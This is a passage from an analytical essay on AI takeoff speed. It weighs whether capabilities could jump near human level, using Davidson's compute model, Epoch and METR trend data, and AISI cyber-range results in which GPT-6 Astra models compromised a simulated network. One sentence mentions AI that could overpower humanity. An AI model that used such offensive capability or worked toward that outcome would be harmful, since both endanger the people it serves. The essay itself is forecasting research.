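| 4 | 0.25% | 78% |

The AI takes four years to go from nearly useless to fairly dependable. The change would be even more gradual across the whole economy, because jobs differ in length and many let workers correct mistakes. Thresholds would cause a jump in the share of tasks AI can do only if many jobs had nearly the same threshold.

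Some people think human ability is a threshold for AI's impact, because an AI slightly worse than people might be little used, while one slightly better could replace them everywhere. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill, and that an AI's advantage over any one person differs from task to task.

In another version of the argument, a machine can replace a worker only once it has a minimum level of every skill the job requires. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to use, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. But people can often use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers did when they relied on computers for navigation long before computers could drive. This doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't use a computer's reaction time.

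The threshold argument has better historical support than the others, because thresholds help explain the jumps made by the transatlantic flight, the ballistic missile and perhaps nuclear weapons. But planes had to meet only a single condition, crossing the ocean, to enter the record for Atlantic crossings, and none did until 1919. The share of cognitive tasks that AI can do depends on thousands of conditions, and AI is unlikely to meet most of them at once.

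### Spare hardware waiting for better algorithms

AGI would probably take far less computing power to run than to develop, so its makers could soon run a huge number of copies, and the amount of intelligence in the world might jump.

According to AI Impacts, the same reasoning would predict jumps in almost all software. A new audio player costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, but on each computer it replaces one that was only slightly worse. If AGI replaces AI that is nearly as good and already runs on the same chips, there is no jump. The spare hardware would cause a jump only if the algorithms suddenly improved.

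*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* reaches the same conclusion. If AI improves gradually, developers can gradually use the available hardware. If a discovery suddenly makes AI much better, spare hardware greatly enlarges the effect, because the new system can use all of it at once. Spare hardware therefore affects the size of a jump more than its likelihood.

A similar argument is that bigger systems may bring disproportionately large gains, as bigger brains seem to have done. But if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would probably already be using very large amounts of it by the time they approached AGI.

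### A method from outside the current approach

Intelligence might depend on one fairly simple idea that nobody has found yet. People who think so point out that evolution produced intelligence relatively quickly, and that the thinking needed to play Go may resemble the thinking needed for many other intellectual tasks. If they are right, a single discovery could provide most of the remaining progress needed to reach AGI.

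AI Impacts replies that people have made many simple inventions, and jumps have still been rare. For the argument to work, intelligence would have to be unusually simple compared with other inventions, and simple inventions would have to cause jumps more often than the historical cases suggest.

The history of superconductors is a reason not to rule out such discoveries, however. Physicists thought the accepted theory forbade superconduction above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the next year they found one that did so above 90 kelvin. Grace notes that the discovery also seems to have started a period of faster progress.

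The reviewer of Davidson's report took the possibility of a new method more seriously than Davidson did. The reviewer argued that chain-of-thought prompting did more than save compute, comparing it to thinking a problem through instead of answering by instinct. A model of AI progress that treats every improvement as a saving in compute can't represent that change. The reviewer also thought that artificial networks might match the brain with only 1% as many connections. Existing systems were then within a factor of ten of that number, so a good enough method might not have needed much more hardware.

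This is a good reason to doubt that Davidson's model covers every kind of progress, but it doesn't show how likely a jump is. A new way of using AI may be different in kind but still work poorly at first and improve over several years.

### What Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety planning on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort rise fairly gradually. Davidson's model relies on much the same assumption. The assumption doesn't limit how fast progress can be in calendar time, and the DeepMind researchers find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway acceleration.

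The assumption lets them test their safety methods on each generation of AI and prepare only for the abilities that might appear over the next several increases in scale. They say AI progress doesn't appear discontinuous enough to make this approach fail. But if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. A developer relying on this approach therefore has reason to worry about even improbable jumps.

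### How the arguments fit together

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project put many of these arguments into a single diagram, in which arrows show how the answer to one question affects the likely answer to another. Its endpoint is AI that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing work, which is close to Davidson's AGI. Whether AI jumps to that level depends on four questions:

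1. **Which arrives last, the hardware or the software?** If it is the hardware, go to question 2. If it is the software, go to question 3.
2. **Is AI with slightly too little compute much less capable than AGI?** If so, the final increase in compute causes a jump.
3. **Is the last piece of software a missing gear?** If so, adding it causes a jump.
4. **If it isn't, how many breakthroughs remain?** The fewer there are, the more of the distance each one has to cover.

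Spare hardware can afterwards make a jump larger or carry AI far beyond human level. The second effect would come after takeoff has ended by Davidson's measure.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts three major approaches in AI so far, and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. "Few" remaining breakthroughs means at most two new approaches and nine smaller breakthroughs, while an intermediate number means three to nine new approaches and 10 to 100 smaller breakthroughs. These categories are rough because the project had no settled definition of a breakthrough and assumed that all were about the same size. "Few" also includes none, in which case developers would reach AGI by enlarging current systems, and the answer would depend on question 2.

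In the project's summary, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect AI to set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself, but only Yudkowsky also expects a separate jump around human level. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still thinks the economy could start doubling every few weeks or months.

### Where Davidson's 6% comes from

Davidson tentatively gives a 6% chance of a substantial jump around the human range. He considers large jumps unlikely because they have been rare in technology, including software and AI, and because they seem more plausible in narrow fields than in something as broad as general intelligence. He also finds the published rebuttals to the arguments for a jump near AGI strong, and thinks they had received no good response after four years.

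The calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report* is short:

1. About 50% of the trends that AI Impacts studied had a substantial jump.
2. The researchers had gone looking for jumps, so Davidson divides this by four, to about 12%.
3. AGI is broad, recent AI progress has been continuous, and a jump needn't happen just before AGI, so he divides by four again, to about 3%.
4. He then raises the figure to about 6% because of an argument from Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, about the transition from chimpanzees to humans.

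Davidson calls this a rough "outside view" argument, one based on how similar cases have turned out. The result depends less on the starting figure than on the divisors, which no data determine. Counting only robust jumps would lower the starting figure from 53% to 42% and the result to about 5%. Dividing by two each time instead of four would have given 25%, and dividing by eight would have given 1.6%.

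The second division is especially hard to judge because it combines three considerations, and timing alone might account for most of it. If the 12% were spread evenly over a century, a three-year takeoff would get only 0.4%. If it were spread instead over the orders of magnitude between the largest training run when Davidson was writing and his central estimate for AGI, takeoff would cover about a third of them and get about 4%. That would leave little of the fourfold reduction for the breadth of AGI and the smoothness of recent progress.

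The final doubling can be checked against a remark in Christiano's essay, which says that the prior probability of his explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees limits how much anyone should learn from that gap. In terms of odds:

new odds of a jump ≤ old odds ÷ *q*

Here *q* is the probability that evolution would have produced the same gap even if AI progress is going to be smooth. If *q* is one-half, the comparison can at most double the odds, which is roughly what Davidson does. Someone who finds Christiano's explanation far-fetched, and so thinks *q* is a tenth, could raise 3% to as much as 24%.

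## Whether measured AI progress has jumped

Davidson gives a jump only a 6% probability, partly because he judged in 2023 that recent AI progress had been continuous. Broad measures of AI have risen fairly steadily since then. They show at most one small jump, in late 2024, and a much more important increase in the rate of progress. Scores on some narrower tests have leapt, and in one of these tests a new model always succeeded where its predecessor had always failed. How a test is scored explains part of this difference.

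### How a pass-or-fail test can leap

If any mistake ruins a 20-step task, an AI can go from rarely finishing it to usually finishing it while its reliability per step rises steadily, as with the 100-step job in the previous section. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 67%. In the table, reliability per step rises by two percentage points a year.

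| Year | Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 90% | 12% |
| 6 | 92% | 19% |
| 7 | 94% | 29% |
| 8 | 96% | 44% |
| 9 | 98% | 67% |

Someone who ran this test in years 0, 5 and 9 would see the pass rate rise by about two points a year over the first five years, and then by 55 points over the next four. By the AI Impacts formula, that is a jump of 21 years, but they would find no jump if they measured reliability per step instead.

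The jump in the pass rate matters to an employer who needs the whole task done. But it doesn't show that the developers made a sudden discovery, and anyone tracking the reliability of single steps could have predicted it. A cruder score that records only whether the AI succeeds more often than it fails exaggerates the change further, because it stays at "no" for the first eight years and switches to "yes" in the ninth.

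### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues surveyed tasks that large language models could do and smaller ones could not. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero across a wide range of model sizes, then rose sharply once training compute passed about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

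Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, came from two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. One gives no credit unless the whole answer is exactly right, so adding long numbers becomes a small version of the 20-step task. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was gradual. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher score.

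Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text, instead of by size. On some tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, even when the researchers used a smooth score. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that such thresholds can be partly predictable. Giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier, and in some cases this let the researchers forecast whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have it.

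So some individual abilities may really arrive abruptly. But the abilities that Wei and colleagues collected appeared at many different levels of compute, which is a reason to expect smoother progress on any measure that covers many tasks.

### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method Epoch uses for a similar index of mathematical ability shows how all-or-nothing questions can produce a smooth measure:

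chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When *a* is high, a small gain in ability takes a model from nearly always failing the question to nearly always answering it correctly. Because the questions differ in difficulty, a steadily improving model makes this change on one question after another.

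The index has one clear break. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

To find out what sort of break this was, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to early results and checked how well it predicted later ones. For three of the measures taken together, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

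On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 points and the line for other models was at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far below the ten years that Davidson requires for a substantial jump. By June 2026 the best models were about 18 points above an extension of the old line, mostly because progress had become faster. The initial gap accounts for less than five of those points.

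Progress along the new line has been very regular. None of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release is much more than two points from the line, which is about two months of progress. A jump equal to ten years of progress, even at the slower rate, would add more than 60 points. The total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is 36 points.

It isn't certain that there was a step. On any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well as the two lines. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI described the change only as a faster pace, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and dated it to April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

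The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where AI is easier to train by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Davidson's 20% and 100% refer to all cognitive tasks, many of which are harder to check than code.

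### METR's task lengths

METR calculates an AI's time horizon from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people, runs the AI on it six times, and fits a curve to the AI's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Each task is scored pass or fail, but METR can detect gradual improvement because the tasks vary in length.

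From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR found that exponential growth fit those results much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. Growth has sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a third-party guide, gives METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 as a doubling every 129 days (range 104 to 158), or about sevenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold before. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

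These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest jump. METR (2026) puts the top of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of about five months of progress at the recent rate. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, or five weeks of progress. The uncertainty is greatest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

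The strongest models have now reached that limit, and by October 2026 the newest ones had no published time horizon. METR's series therefore can't show whether there was a jump in the second half of 2026. In November METR estimated by other means that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, which would be another change of rate. According to Globaia, METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

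### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report on a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, that included the company's own index of progress. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that the index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up the research.

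If that explanation is right, Argon could be above the trend without any jump in Davidson's sense, because a company that suddenly spends much more on a training run should get a model ahead of its usual schedule. To find such a jump, someone would have to compare Argon's score with the effective compute used to train it. To count as substantial, the excess would also have to be at least about 11 points on DeepMind's index, which is ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

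The same safety report describes a "significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in the areas DeepMind monitors for danger, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is compatible with steady progress on the overall index, because a model can improve sharply in a few fields and less in others. The step may also reflect Google catching up with its competitors, which would be a jump for Google without any improvement in the best AI available. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the model a substantial advance for Google but still prefers its rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic.

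DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since given a different explanation. He said in an interview that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models, as described in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Later models may show which explanation is better. If Argon benefited from a single increase in compute, progress should continue at its old rate from a higher level. If AI is speeding up the research, each new model should pull further ahead of the old trend.

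### The simulated network that GPT-6 Astra broke into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much sharper contrast in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The AI had to recover, without hints, an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that can itself be used to log in.

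OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

The prediction was for a harder test than the one AISI ran. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network.

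Other tests of the same two models show large but less absolute gains. The security company Irregular ran two of the tests in the table and describes them in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether they can carry out complete attacks. OpenAI reported the results for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

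| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |

The two models differed greatly on Zero Energy but showed no clear difference on the elite challenges. The gains were smaller outside cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra seven points higher on an index of coding agents and about 90 Elo points higher on long office tasks. Under the usual Elo formula, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

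The contrast may also be less sharp than it looks because there were few runs. If AISI gave Sol twelve attempts too, Sol had a 5% chance of failing them all even with a true success rate of 22%. Astra had the same chance of succeeding eleven times in a row with a true rate of 76%. In a 20-step task, the success rate rises from 22% to 76% if reliability per step improves from about 93% to 99%. This is the most cautious reading of the results, and the real improvement was probably larger.

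On an earlier simulated network, AISI tracked how many milestones each model reached, which shows whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding. Zero Energy has no planted route to divide into milestones. Its pass rate also can't rise further, because both Astra models now always succeed. Progress continued after the pass rate reached its maximum, since GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

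AISI's measurements of task length are better evidence of a break in cyber capability. In December 2025, the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By May 2026, AISI had found that the doubling time was shorter and that the newest models were above even the faster trend. AISI describes the gains made by two of these models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as "jumps".

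Those two models came from different companies within weeks of each other. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. This favours a shared acceleration over a discovery by one laboratory. AISI's forecasts are further evidence for that, since AISI kept raising them during 2026 and progress kept exceeding them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. A single jump would more likely produce one large forecasting error, followed by smaller ones.

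### Progress hidden between releases

The public sees only the models that companies release, so steady progress inside a laboratory can look sudden from outside. For example, AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview from different points in its development. The earlier version failed to complete a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, but AISI reports that the later one completed both that network and its simulated office network.

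There was a similar gap before GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming model's cyber abilities might reach the most dangerous level in the company's safety framework. Its strongest public model was still GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been two points below Epoch's trend when it came out. If Astra was exactly on the trend when OpenAI released it in September, it would have been about 4.5 points above Sol. OpenAI's public models would then have made nearly four months of progress in two months, without anything unusual happening at the frontier.

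Under the AI Impacts formula, a change in how long companies hold models back can create a jump, but a long wait between releases doesn't by itself. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 14 points a year, and the company usually waits nine months before releasing a model. If it then releases a new model immediately, the public record rises 10.5 points above its trend. Outsiders see a nine-month jump, although the company's researchers have progressed at their usual rate.

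Such a false jump can't be larger than the delay that caused it, so a delay of a few months can't produce a ten-year jump. It could still mislead someone trying to time a takeoff that lasts only a year or two. Delays can also hide a real jump for as long as a company keeps the model private. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends monitoring several indicators of AI progress much more often than once a year, and having laboratories track how much of their own research AI has automated.

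### What smooth progress implies about later jumps

Epoch's results since GPT-4 cover about three and a half years and show no jump as large as a year of progress. How reassuring this is depends on how rare jumps are. The table assumes jumps happen at random at a constant average rate.

| Average frequency of jumps | Chance of none in 3.5 years | Chance of at least one in a three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
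| One a year | 3% | 95% |
| One every 3 years | 31% | 63% |
| One every 10 years | 70% | 26% |
| One every 50 years | 93% | 6% |

The smooth record makes yearly jumps very unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against rare ones. Someone who thought jumps were equally likely to happen once a decade or never should lower the probability of once-a-decade jumps only from 50% to 41%. The last row matches Davidson's 6%, and if jumps are that rare, a few smooth years give almost no reason to revise the figure.

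The lack of a large jump so far is stronger evidence against a future one if the chance of a jump depends on how far AI advances rather than on how much time passes. Effective compute has grown by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of roughly four since GPT-4. Davidson expects the same amount of growth between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI, so AI has already advanced that far once without a large jump. But this is only one trial, and if a third of such stretches contained a jump, there would still have been a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

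Nearly all the progress since GPT-4 has come from language models and improvements to them, so the record is weaker evidence about what a completely different method would do. Reasoning models are the closest thing to a test, because they were an important new way of using AI, of the kind that Davidson's reviewer thought might bring human-level AI suddenly. They produced a jump worth about nine months of progress at most, and more than doubled the rate of progress. If the next new method has a similar effect, a forecaster who allows only for jumps, and not for faster progress, will miss most of it.

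## Other assumptions that bias the estimate toward slow or fast takeoff

Davidson told Benjamin Hilton, a reader of his post, that allowing for jumps would only make takeoff faster, and added that his conclusions might be biased toward slow takeoff in other ways. Hilton's questions appear in full in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a copy of the post with its comments. Davidson's reply links to these other biases without naming them. The closest thing to a list of them in his published summary is its strongest case for a fast takeoff, but he may have meant a different passage.

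Davidson's case for fast takeoff has five points. The effective FLOP gap might be only about one order of magnitude. Investment could rise ten- to a hundredfold very quickly. A simpler model of intelligence predicts a takeoff of two years or less. Capabilities may jump. Finally, the period that matters most for safety may be shorter than the one Davidson measures, because AI that could give clear warning of its dangers probably arrives after AI can do 20% of tasks, and AI that could overpower humanity probably arrives before AI can do all of them. Davidson's case for slow takeoff rests on a wide effective FLOP gap, slow growth in chip production, missing inputs such as data, and the decades AI took to master board games.

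Correcting an assumption can change how long takeoff lasts, when AGI arrives, or both.

### The compute needed for AGI

Davidson's median estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP for training AGI is higher than some other people's, so he also ran the simulations with a median of about 10³¹. The lower requirement shortens takeoff and makes AGI arrive sooner.

| | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
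|---|---|---|
| Median time from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Median time from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2030 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2034 |
| Full automation, 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |

Takeoff lasts less than a year in roughly 30% of the second set of runs, twice the share in the first, based on interpolation between the published percentiles. Davidson's personal probability of such a takeoff rises proportionally less, from about 25% to about 40%, according to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. A lower requirement also shortens takeoff much less when measured on research tasks, where the median falls by only 14%.

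In Davidson's single runs, full automation comes in 2038 with a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and a gap of three orders of magnitude, in 2044 with 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of four, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of six. Each thousandfold increase in the requirement delays full automation by about six years.

Progress since 2023 gives some idea of which requirement is closer to the truth. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and effective compute has grown by roughly four orders of magnitude since then, so the largest current runs use about 3 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. Better algorithms between 2020 and 2023 may add another order of magnitude. At the recent growth rate of 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, AGI should be six to eighteen months away if it takes 10³¹ FLOP, and five or six years away if it takes 10³⁶.

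In Davidson's best-guess run, AI starts automating tasks only when effective compute reaches 10³⁰ FLOP. At about that level, AI was already completing a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. This suggests that AGI requires less than 10³⁶ FLOP, but the evidence is weak because AI research is probably easier to automate than most work. If AI is still far from AGI at the end of 2028, a requirement near 10³¹ FLOP will look too low.

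### How fast software improves

Davidson's cautious doubling time of 2.5 years for software was long even by the measurements available in 2023. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* cites doubling times for image recognition of 16 months from OpenAI and 10 months from Epoch AI. By early 2025, algorithmic efficiency was doubling in less than eight months.

In the toy calculation, the last three orders of magnitude take 7.5 years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, of which software supplies about 0.14. If software efficiency doubles every eight months instead, software supplies 0.45, the total rises to about 0.72, and the same three orders of magnitude take 4.2 years, even without AI helping with the research.

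Faster software progress also shortens the wait before takeoff. Davidson estimates that a less cautious assumption would bring AGI two to five years sooner. But the eight-month figure may be too optimistic for the whole of takeoff, because it describes recent systems in fields where AI was already improving, and the last tasks may need kinds of training whose algorithms improve more slowly.

Hilton questioned the method behind the software forecast as well as the number. Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, the kind behind Jones's equation, and Hilton thought such models had little empirical support. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson replies that they fit the data better than the alternatives, and that extending past trends would underestimate progress if research effort grows faster than before. He also gave the returns to research a wide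 range in the Monte Carlo analysis, because the historical relationship may not last.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommended running the model from 2012 to test how well it predicted the next decade, and looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The model has already failed one such test, since effective compute has grown much faster than it predicted for the years before takeoff.

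### Whether hardware and software gains compound

Davidson multiplies computing power by software quality, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. The reviewer thinks software quality should instead be an exponent:

Davidson's version: effective compute = hardware × software

The reviewer's version: effective compute = hardware ^ software

The main evidence is the change from LSTMs to transformers, which helped more at larger scales. The reviewer also points out that if the second version is right, algorithms should improve faster on harder tasks, where training runs are larger. Some published measurements of algorithmic progress show this pattern, but at least one set doesn't show it clearly.

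The reviewer's estimate that Davidson may undervalue such a change by a factor of about 150 applies to the whole distance from the training runs of 2023 to AGI. It therefore mostly affects the arrival date. The effect on the length of takeoff is smaller. With the measured exponent of 1.18, each order of magnitude of compute counts as 1.18 under the older design:

remaining gap = 4 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 3.4 orders of magnitude

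One such change before takeoff would shorten the distance by about 15%. Three would shorten it by 39%, to about 2.4 orders of magnitude. These figures assume that each new design improves on the last by as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Growth measured in large recent runs already includes some of this benefit, so adding all of it to a forecast that uses the 2025 growth rate would count that part twice.

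### Letting AI think for longer

AI can often do better on a problem if it spends more computing power on its answer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which having a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and choose the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Developers might therefore reach AGI-level performance with a smaller training run, for example by training with a tenth of the compute and giving the finished system 100 times as long to think.

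They would probably have plenty of computing power for this, since the world could by then run trillions of AIs, while only tens of thousands of people work on the software for leading AI. Davidson thinks using this spare capacity could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, perhaps more. Including this effect in the best-guess run brings AGI forward by about five years.

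*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* rates the omission of the tradeoff between training and thinking time from the default settings as one of the report's most serious problems. Davidson saw a conflict between experiments, which supported trading training for thinking time over a few orders of magnitude, and a theoretical argument that seemed to allow it without limit. The reviewer saw no conflict and supplied a theoretical model in which the trade stops working after about three orders of magnitude.

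The effect on the length of takeoff is less certain. If longer thinking helps mainly with the hardest tasks, it narrows the gap and shortens takeoff. If it helps just as much with the tasks that make up the first 20%, takeoff begins and ends earlier but lasts just as long.

Reasoning models have since shown that longer thinking is useful well beyond the examples Davidson had in 2023. They entered Epoch AI's index about nine months ahead of the trend for other models. But they also get extra training in how to reason, so their results don't show how much thinking time alone can replace. Their gains have been clearest in mathematics and programming, so some of the benefit may come in tasks AI would have automated early anyway.

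### How much the remaining human work slows research

The limit on how much partial automation can speed up research depends on a number that Davidson calls *ρ*, which sets how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. If AI takes over a fraction *x* of tasks, the limit is:

largest gain = (1 ÷ (1 − *x*))^(1 + 1 ÷ (−*ρ*))

The closer *ρ* is to zero, the weaker the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

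| Value of *ρ* | Largest gain with 26% of tasks automated | Largest gain with 50% automated |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.5 | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| −0.25 | 4.5 times | 32 times |

When the substitution parameter is exactly zero, the equation becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that economists often use, and the effect of adding AI labour has no upper limit. Davidson told Hilton that the value he chose gives a slower takeoff than Cobb–Douglas would. He based it on evidence that he considers only weakly relevant, so it is one of the easier inputs to dispute.

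The 26% column uses AI's share of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is within the range of 1.35 to 2.5 times that Davidson's best guess allows. This check is rough, because the share of work that AI completes may differ from the share of tasks in Davidson's sense, and extra spending on chips could also have sped up progress. But it doesn't suggest that his bottleneck is much too strong.

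The reviewer also says that before AI can do everything people do, it will probably do some useful kinds of thinking that people can't do at all. The model counts only work that people already do, so this could make both AI research and the economy grow faster than it predicts.

### Experiments and training runs take time

Other limits on research may make takeoff slower than the model predicts. Davidson includes computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck on software progress, but he is guessing at how strong the bottleneck is. He also lists software's dependence on hardware as an argument for a slow takeoff, since many software advances may need larger experiments than existing chips allow.

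The simulations also leave out training time. A training run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues think this is probably the most important limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In the fastest 1% of the main simulations, takeoff lasts less than four months, which leaves time for only one such run. If crossing the gap took four generations of AI, trained one after another for at least three months each, takeoff would last at least a year. A minimum time per generation matters much less in a ten-year takeoff, so including it would mainly remove the shortest results.

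Adding researchers may also help less than the model assumes, because they can duplicate each other's work. The model's penalty for this duplication is the third most important input for takeoff speed in Davidson's analysis. In the interactive version of the model, a substantially larger penalty can move full automation from 2040 to 2045. A larger penalty would limit the benefit of adding millions of AI researchers, so it should lengthen takeoff too.

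### A simpler model in which intelligence has one scale

Davidson also tried a model in which intelligence is a single quantity, so AI surpasses people at every task at the same time. Takeoff in this model lasts about six months to two years.

Such a model gives short takeoff times because the gap it uses can be small. The comparison between human and chimpanzee brains, for example, is consistent with a gap of only one order of magnitude. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that effective compute will grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. One order of magnitude takes about 17 months at fivefold growth and six months at a hundredfold.

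Davidson objects that AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others, as machines have in the past. He suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, without coming close to automating all of them.

AI's recent progress supports the objection. Progress sped up in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML's problems, whereas an AI with one general level of ability should have improved more evenly. The simpler model is still a reasonable warning that if many jobs needed much the same mix of skills, AI could become good enough for most of them at nearly the same time.

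### Whether the gap is too small

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues for a wider gap than the simpler model suggests. It uses the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. The area of each region represents the value of the work, and its height represents how hard the work is for AI compared with people. The gap depends on the differences in height across the whole landscape.

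By this reasoning, evidence about one kind of task may be misleading. A study of Go can exaggerate the gap because it covers everyone from beginners to champions, although only the best players earn a living from the game. It can also understate the gap because it doesn't measure how much harder some other job might be for AI.

The reviewer also thinks that separate sources of difficulty may add up. If the hardest language task needs four orders of magnitude more compute than the easiest, and learning by trial and error adds another four, then the hardest trial-and-error task needs eight orders of magnitude more compute than the easiest language task.

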